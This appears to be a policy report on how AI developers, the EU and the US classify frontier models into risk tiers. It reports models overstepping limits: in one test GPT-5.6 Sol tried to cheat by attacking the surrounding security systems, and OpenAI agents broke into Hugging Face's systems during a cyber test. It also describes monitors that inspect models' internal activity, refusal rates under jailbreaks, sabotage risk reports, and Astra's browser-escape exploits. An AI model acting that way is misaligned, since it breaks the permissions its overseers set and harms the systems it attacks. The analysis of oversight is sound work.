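The largest AI developers sort their own models into capability tiers, under policies they wrote. Their staff run the tests and their executives decide the classification, sometimes after outsiders have checked the work. OpenAI and Anthropic have several times given a new model the precautions of a higher tier because they couldn't show that it belonged in a lower one.

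### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields. A High model significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model could create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI also used to have "low" and "medium" levels, but dropped them because it had not used them in its work.

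| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
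| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineering assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

If a model is rated High in any of the three fields, OpenAI has to protect its weights against theft. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs further safeguards before OpenAI uses it widely in-house, in case the model itself does something harmful. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI has to stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

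OpenAI's staff run automated tests on every covered model before release. They test a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best harness available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. If testers suspect a model is deliberately underperforming, they can use a cautious upper estimate instead.

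The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. The group can ask outside experts for deeper study. It recommends a course of action, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. He can also decide without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

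### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on biosafety levels, in September 2023. Its models ran under ASL-2 safeguards until one reached a threshold that called for ASL-3, which added stronger protection against misuse and theft. An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were far enough below the threshold, or if the company had put ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model didn't need anything stronger.

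Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The April text (Anthropic, 2026) lists four thresholds and no longer organises the precautions by level, although "ASL-3" remains a name for existing protections. Anthropic calls the two chemical and biological thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 for short.

| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
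| CB-1, known weapons | Significantly help someone with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better |
| CB-2, new weapons | Significantly help, for example, a moderately funded team with experts to cause far more damage than COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and advise governments on early detection |
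| High-stakes sabotage | Use its access to sensitive systems to make a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, and on how Anthropic monitors it |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, research much stronger security, and publish findings for outside review |

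Anthropic revised the wording of CB-2 in May 2026. CB-1 is close to OpenAI's High level in biology, and CB-2 largely overlaps with Critical. The companies' planned responses differ more. Under its framework, OpenAI halts development at Critical until suitable safeguards exist, whereas Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections.

The policy also recommends more ambitious precautions for the whole industry, though Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For CB-2, these precautions would probably include security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers from stealing the model's weights.

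Anthropic's staff test its models. Under the October 2024 policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer had to approve any finding that a new model was safely below the thresholds, according to a discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. This put the burden of proof on whoever wanted the lower tier. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of Anthropic's board, has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports. The trust also approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to the company's record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

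Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Without precautions, a model at one of these levels could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before releasing such a model, the company reviews a safety case, a detailed analysis intended to show that it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. It does the same before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Google DeepMind has a level for models that can manipulate people's beliefs on a harmful scale, a risk that OpenAI handles outside its framework. In April 2026, Google DeepMind also added a lower set of levels to catch less extreme risks sooner, whereas OpenAI dropped its lower levels.

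### Higher precautions without proof

OpenAI's framework has a partial default rule. If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, staff start working on the safeguards before anyone has formally decided whether it does. In practice, both OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further and released models with the higher tier's safeguards already in place.

Anthropic did this first, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could no longer clearly rule out that the model could help someone with basic training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, though it hadn't established this. It therefore released the model under ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (separate programs that check for dangerous requests and answers) and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the protections. Anthropic also concluded that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4, the next level up.

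OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, in July 2025. It treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had started strengthening its safeguards in June, when its models were approaching the threshold, so it could apply them at launch.

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but couldn't rule it out. It had already begun to plan and test as though each new model might be High in cybersecurity. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex and strengthened them with each later launch.

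These decisions resemble Europe's rule of putting a microbe in the highest risk group it might belong to when its classification is uncertain. They also caused the companies fairly little trouble. The safeguards already existed, so each company could release its product on time and skip the slow studies needed to settle the question. But filters sometimes block harmless work by legitimate users, such as biologists and security researchers.

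Anthropic tried a different compromise in February 2026 for its AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned a model's ability to automate entry-level AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but admitted that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and more subjective. So it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work, similar to the one its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. The report lets outsiders examine the main risk even if they disagree with the classification.

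### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to apply precautions to GPT-6 Astra before it had finished writing them. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of promising test results and some expert assessments, it concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It had classified earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High at most. OpenAI announced this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), while it was still testing the model. It didn't explain which part of the definition of Critical was in doubt.

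OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began to monitor Astra whenever the model used tools, even outside training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger programs, which examine what the model did. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run a model.

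Part of the slowdown had a different cause. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models, including Astra, for two weeks. It kept a larger training run for future versions of Astra on hold until 28 August. The delay is therefore an imperfect measure of how much OpenAI will give up when a model's classification is uncertain.

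OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the additional evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but its training data might have included some of those flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also found two previously unknown flaws.

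Experts then tried the model on a well-defended browser and operating system. The model built an attack that, once the browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

The definition requires success against "many" critical systems. The published examples cover a browser and an operating system, so OpenAI must have judged that the ability would extend to others. That judgment was cautious and probably sound, since both are among the hardest targets in ordinary use. A company that wanted the lower tier could have decided that these examples did not amount to "many".

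OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. In its tests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. These figures don't include the effect of separate filters. Another test gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. That is encouraging, but a model that recognised the trap could get the same score. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, then extend access to more defenders.

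It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own halt rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified how it would respond to Critical models. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework, and smaller-scale training continued.

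The September post gives two general aims for Critical models: to stop attackers from misusing them and to stop the models from taking unauthorised actions themselves. It describes how Astra's safeguards serve these aims, but it doesn't set a measurable standard for the next Critical model. A strict reader could conclude that all development of Astra should have stopped in August. OpenAI could reply that it hadn't yet found the model to be Critical, and that the framework calls for additional safeguards instead of a halt for models only forecast to reach that level.

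The case shows a weakness in treating uncertain models as higher-tier. The approach works well when the higher tier has precautions a developer can apply at once. When the only written precaution is to stop, the developer has a strong reason to leave the classification undecided or to decide that its existing safeguards are enough. OpenAI did later hold back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

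### When developers reassess a model

Early policies tied new tests to growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of a developer's methods. If a developer uses three times as much compute and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough.

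Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute during training and every three months. As a safety buffer, the tests had to give enough warning that effective compute could grow another sixfold before the model became dangerous. A model that barely passed one test would still be a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 short of the danger point if the next test came after a fourfold increase.

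The buffer was hard to establish. Anthropic's review of the first year reported that its methods couldn't predict capabilities with confidence, so in one field it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. That explanation is reasonable, although extending a deadline it had missed invites suspicion.

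Growth in compute has also become a less reliable signal of new abilities. In 2025 OpenAI noted that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before. A trigger based on compute could miss these gains, as well as gains from a better harness.

OpenAI now tests any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't cover. That includes every frontier model it plans to release, and agents that substantially advance what AI can do, even if only its own staff use them. It also includes existing models whose conditions of use change greatly, such as when OpenAI publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune them.

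If a model is below High, fine-tuned or compressed versions of it, and models that OpenAI trains to imitate it, ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. This avoids a lot of needless testing, but someone has to guess whether a model's abilities have grown before testing it. Under the old rule, an outsider with the compute figures could have checked whether a test was due.

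Anthropic has moved from testing intervals towards regular reports on all its released models. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the reports appear every three to six months. In May 2026, Anthropic refined its rules for updates on individual models between reports.

### A threshold met by forecast

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared in a November 2026 filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based the declaration on models it expected to build.

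A company can meet this threshold if it sees or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would have had without much help from AI. Anthropic defines this as two years' progress in one, so if effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9). Automation, rather than hiring or buying more computers, must also plausibly account for much of the increase. OpenAI's comparable measure for Critical requires progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months.

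The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, is dated one day before the filing. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic wrote in the card that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is consistent with the filing, which concerns the direction of the company's research rather than one model.

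Relying on forecasts makes sense here because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research behind it is over. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A forecast can also give a company time to prepare. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October the company completed one of the precautions planned for this threshold, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. It had compared the system with the combined efforts of outsiders in its reward programme.

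But an outsider can't easily check a forecast. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's statement was accurate, but readers of the redacted report couldn't have known how close the figure was to two. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

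METR could at least examine that evidence. The filing doesn't specify which future models were behind the November decision, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Anthropic has also kept METR from publishing some of its forecasts because they might help competitors.

### Can developers grade themselves?

The main criticism is that developers write the thresholds, decide whether their models have crossed them, and can later change both the thresholds and the decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards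 don't fully explain the low scores.

Some of the gaps directly affect classification. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The policies often describe serious steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider", which commit the company to almost nothing. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

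The study scored written commitments, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. It also predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, which made the criticism more pointed. Anthropic had previously promised to delay development that might be dangerous. It now says it won't necessarily stop if a competitor has already released a comparable or better model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Mowshowitz argued in an earlier post that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, and that this would make future agreements between companies and governments harder. He credited Anthropic for announcing the change in advance.

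Anthropic replies that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It also argues that nobody can yet specify exactly which tests and precautions will be right. In April 2026, Anthropic made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

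Under a related exception in its framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

Stelling and colleagues warn that standards defined by comparison with competitors could fall across the industry. Suppose two companies have safeguards worth 8 and 10 on some scale, and a third releases an equally capable model with safeguards worth 2. The first two could then weaken their safeguards to 3 and still have stronger ones than the third. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether that condition is met.

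There is a good case for letting developers classify their own models first, because they have the weights and test results before anyone else, and a new model can be dangerous before an outside body has had time to examine it. A developer that puts its own model in a higher tier also deserves some trust, because doing so usually puts it at a disadvantage. OpenAI's decision on Astra, for example, delayed a major product.

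A decision to place a model in a lower tier needs more scrutiny, because it saves the developer money and time. American explosives law addresses the same conflict of interest by requiring an examiner with no financial stake in the manufacturer. Both companies allow for some outside review, but OpenAI's framework lets the company decide when a model needs it. California's frontier AI law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. This makes a framework's commitments enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to commit to less.

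Anthropic classifies its own models, but its policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is good enough.

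## The European Union: models presumed to carry systemic risk

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts the most advanced AI models in a category with stricter rules. A model normally enters this category once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it must follow the stricter rules unless the European Commission agrees.

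### How a model enters the category

The Act's rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks well. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10²³ FLOP as a rough minimum, with exceptions for models that do one narrow job, such as transcribing speech. A company that develops such a model and releases it in the EU is its provider, and generally has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

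The stricter category covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. Their providers must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve.

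The only number in Article 51 is the training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments of text. At six operations per weight per fragment, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³), nearly four times the threshold. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade press article, cites the same figure from Austria's regulator.

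Lawmakers had a practical reason for using compute. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a copy of one of the Act's explanatory notes, acknowledges that people may understand a model's full abilities better after its release, but a developer knows the compute beforehand.

For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The first three listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* are the number of weights, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute. Others include test results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, so a model could enter the systemic-risk category partly because it is popular.

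### From notification to decision

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion fragments of text. Training will take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the company knows before it starts that the model will pass the threshold. *Article 52*, also on the European Commission's website, gives the company two weeks from then to notify the Commission. The company has to report its estimate to two significant figures and explain the calculation. If the estimate were below the threshold, the company would still have to track its compute during training and afterwards.

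The company can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. For example, it might train several small models in the same way and use their scores to predict that the finished model will be much less capable than the leading models. The company bears the burden of proof, and the Commission considers whether its arguments "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question.

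A provider can't keep a model out of the category by promising good safeguards, because the Commission considers that a capable model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which its provider must keep managing. For models that enter through the compute threshold, the category is therefore closer to a capability tier than to a risk tier, despite its name.

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, the company can see a draft of the decision and respond. If the Commission accepts them, the stricter duties end when the company hears of the decision. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the information it gave turns out to have been seriously incomplete or wrong.

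Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and contesting the classification doesn't suspend the provider's duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the legal condition. If the company's training run takes 90 days at a steady rate, its total passes 10²⁵ floating-point operations on day 50. The guidelines also call for providers to assess risks from the start of pretraining and throughout the model's life, so a careful company would begin before day 50.

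The Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The panel must give the facts and its reasons for concern in the alert, but the Commission decides whether to designate the model.

| How the model enters | Who acts | When the stricter duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | The provider notifies the Commission | When the model meets the condition, even if the provider contests it |
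| The same, but the provider fails to notify | The Commission designates the model and may fine the provider | When the model met the condition |
| Equivalent capabilities or impact under Annex XIII | The Commission designates the model | When the provider hears of the decision |

After a designation under Annex XIII, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months. Article 52 doesn't offer this reassessment to a provider whose arguments against the presumption have failed.

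### Two defaults, one on each side of the threshold

The AI Act puts models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in the higher tier by default. American law similarly puts every new type of medical device in class III. But a class III device generally can't be sold without approval, whereas the AI Act doesn't require approval before release. The company in the example could sell its model while the Commission considers its arguments, though a slow decision would mean more work because the company would have to follow the stricter rules in the meantime.

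In practice, models below the compute threshold fall into the lower tier by default. Article 51 covers any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. But unless the Commission changes the thresholds or adds benchmarks, the only triggers for notification under the guidelines are this threshold and a related one for modified models. A developer that builds an unusually capable model with less compute doesn't have to notify the Commission, so the Commission has to find the model itself.

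Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. This includes Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024.

### Providers' own tiers under the Code of Practice

The legal category doesn't distinguish between a model slightly above the threshold and one trained with fifty times as much compute. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds finer tiers within the category, which providers define themselves. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic has signed it, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, and so has OpenAI.

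The Code asks signatories to define "systemic risk tiers" for each risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, although a provider can add other factors, such as estimates of expected harm. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Tiers are compulsory for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. If a risk isn't acceptable, the provider can't go ahead with developing or releasing the model.

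The High and Critical levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are capability tiers, because they describe what a model can do. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol no higher than High and GPT-6 Astra as Critical. Training each model almost certainly took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the AI Act would put them in the same category, although OpenAI requires much stronger precautions for Astra.

However, OpenAI's tiers don't fully match the Code. Astra has already reached Critical, the framework's highest cybersecurity tier, so OpenAI needs to add a higher one if it relies on these tiers to comply with the Code. This requirement is useful because it makes a company plan its response to an advance before it happens. OpenAI also handles manipulation outside its framework, so it would need to define tiers for that risk elsewhere.

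Providers also have to make someone responsible for applying the tiers. The Code requires them to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) suggests how to do this, partly by drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries. Separating these responsibilities may make it harder for the team that wants to release a model to choose the model's tier, but it doesn't make different companies' tiers comparable.

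Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has little power over the definitions it must enforce. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would help officials see why two companies had put similar models in different tiers, but they would still need a basis for deciding which company was right.

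### The system in late 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

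Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their stricter duties, according to Mätzler, so the AI Office must have a working idea of which providers are in the category. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of these models, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, neither the list nor any designation appears to be public. Without a list, a business that builds on a model has to rely on the provider to say whether the stricter rules apply.

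The scientific panel is now in place, with 60 members serving two-year terms, and its work includes model classification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. It had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, but there is no public sign that it has issued an alert. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. These could help it find models that providers haven't notified it about.

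EU lawmakers amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, but the compute threshold in Article 51 is still 10²⁵ FLOP in the text of 27 July. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but no proposal to do so appears to be public.

In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In an open letter summarised in the same newsletter, three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

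### Is a rebuttable presumption a good default?

A presumption is most useful before anyone has tested the model. The regulator needs only the compute estimate to apply it, and the provider gains nothing by withholding evidence. Under the old American rule for chemicals, by contrast, companies benefited from running no tests. The provider of a harmless model also has a chance to rebut the presumption, which America's law on fentanyl-related substances does not offer for harmless substances.

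A mistaken classification also imposes a fairly small burden. The guidelines call for measures proportionate to the risks, so a provider whose large model turns out to be mediocre shouldn't need the security of a leading developer. It still has to do the assessments and paperwork, which a small company will find harder than OpenAI would.

However, a provider has to submit its rebuttal with its notification, which may be due before training has begun. At that point it can only forecast what the model will be able to do. Even Anthropic has had trouble forecasting capabilities, and most smaller providers are unlikely to do better. The procedure would be fairer if Article 52 gave providers a second opportunity to rebut once they had tested the finished model.

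Another problem is that the definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced models of the day, so it measures the model's rank more than its danger. Suppose a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon leads the field in January, and ten better models appear by December. A second developer then releases a model with the same ability as the January one. That developer could argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. The Commission could still designate the model under Annex XIII, but the tests needed to justify that might take months. A fixed description of dangerous abilities, like the ones in OpenAI's framework, would avoid this problem with relative rank.

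The Commission also depends on providers to report their compute honestly. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could choose assumptions that bring the estimate down to 9.5 × 10²⁴. Radiation regulators can measure a source's activity themselves, but outsiders can't do the same for a finished model's training compute. The open letter's signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify these figures and companies' test results. The Commission can already demand documents, so it could start by checking the records of providers that report figures just below the threshold.

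Even if providers report honest figures, the threshold will miss some dangerous models. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* points out that an efficient model below the threshold may have more dangerous abilities than an inefficient one just above it. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious weakness than burdening a harmless one, because the harmless model's provider can contest the mistake and has every reason to do so. When a dangerous model is missed, the only people with a reason to object may be those it could harm, and they probably won't know enough about it to complain. The scientific panel's alerts are the best remedy the Act offers, but they will work only if the panel can test models before it has a reason to suspect them.

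## The United States: the "covered frontier model" designation

The US government has a single tier for powerful AI models, the "covered frontier model". A model qualifies if it is good enough at cyberattacks, but the required score is secret, and developers choose whether to submit their models for testing. The US tier is based on what a model can do, whereas the European threshold is based on the amount of computing used to build it. Capability is more closely related to the danger but harder for outsiders to check.

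### What the order sets up

President Trump created the "covered frontier model" tier on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An early draft would have made government vetting compulsory, and the draft Trump declined to sign in May gave the government 90 days with each model. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* reports that he put off the signing because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. The final version is voluntary and cuts the 90 days to 30.

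Section 3 of the order gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmark is a secret set of tests that measure models' cyber abilities, and a model that scores above a set threshold counts as a covered frontier model.

The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, makes the determination. The Director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Read literally, the order lets the Director decide only where the threshold lies. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes the order to also let the Director decide whether each model crosses that threshold. Her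 reading is more practical, since someone has to answer developers who ask whether their model is covered.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get the model, with protections for the developer's trade secrets. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners.

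Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of hospitals and banks on 31 March. It can give the government access to the model from 1 March. If officials discover on 20 March that the model can break into a power company's network, they can ask the developer to wait and help the power company fix the flaws, but section 3 gives them no power to stop the release.

Under a final clause, section 3 doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The clause limits what agencies can do under the order, but doesn't remove powers they have under other laws, such as those on export controls.

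The designation brings fewer precautions than most of the tiers described so far. Its main effect is to give the government and selected defenders a head start. Another part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The month's head start is useful if defenders can find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers get a similar model. But Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that the order has no criteria for choosing the trusted partners. The order also doesn't list any safeguards that a covered model must have.

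A model that nobody submits has no designation, and its developer can release it without further steps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract hackers.

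Because the designation depends only on cyber ability, it doesn't cover a model that is excellent at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking. The order gives developers no way to appeal a designation and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The European Union does let a provider contest its classification.

### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

The government intervened before the framework was ready. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the suspension lasted 19 days and was imposed through an export-control order. The Congressional Research Service links the suspension to advanced cyber capabilities and distinguishes it from the executive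 order's voluntary approach.

Export controls, which normally restrict what people can send abroad or share with foreigners, rest on separate legislation. The government therefore didn't need a finished benchmark to act against Anthropic, and the clause against licensing in section 3 didn't prevent it from doing so.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a milder restriction, a two-week rollout to selected customers only. Both restrictions had ended by early August, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing which organisations were approved for access. De Mooy objects that the review process in these weeks relied on government pressure, with no published criteria or fixed timelines.

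Speed was an advantage. The DEA's emergency procedure took six months to control a nitazene. A model that can break into well-defended networks could do a lot of damage in that time, so a government needs a way to act within days.

But a control imposed quickly can still have a published standard and an end date. The Commerce Department's 2020 control on software for analysing satellite images had both, and other companies could check their own programs against the description. In the summer of 2026, a developer whose model was slightly weaker than Mythos had no comparable way to tell whether that model would be controlled next.

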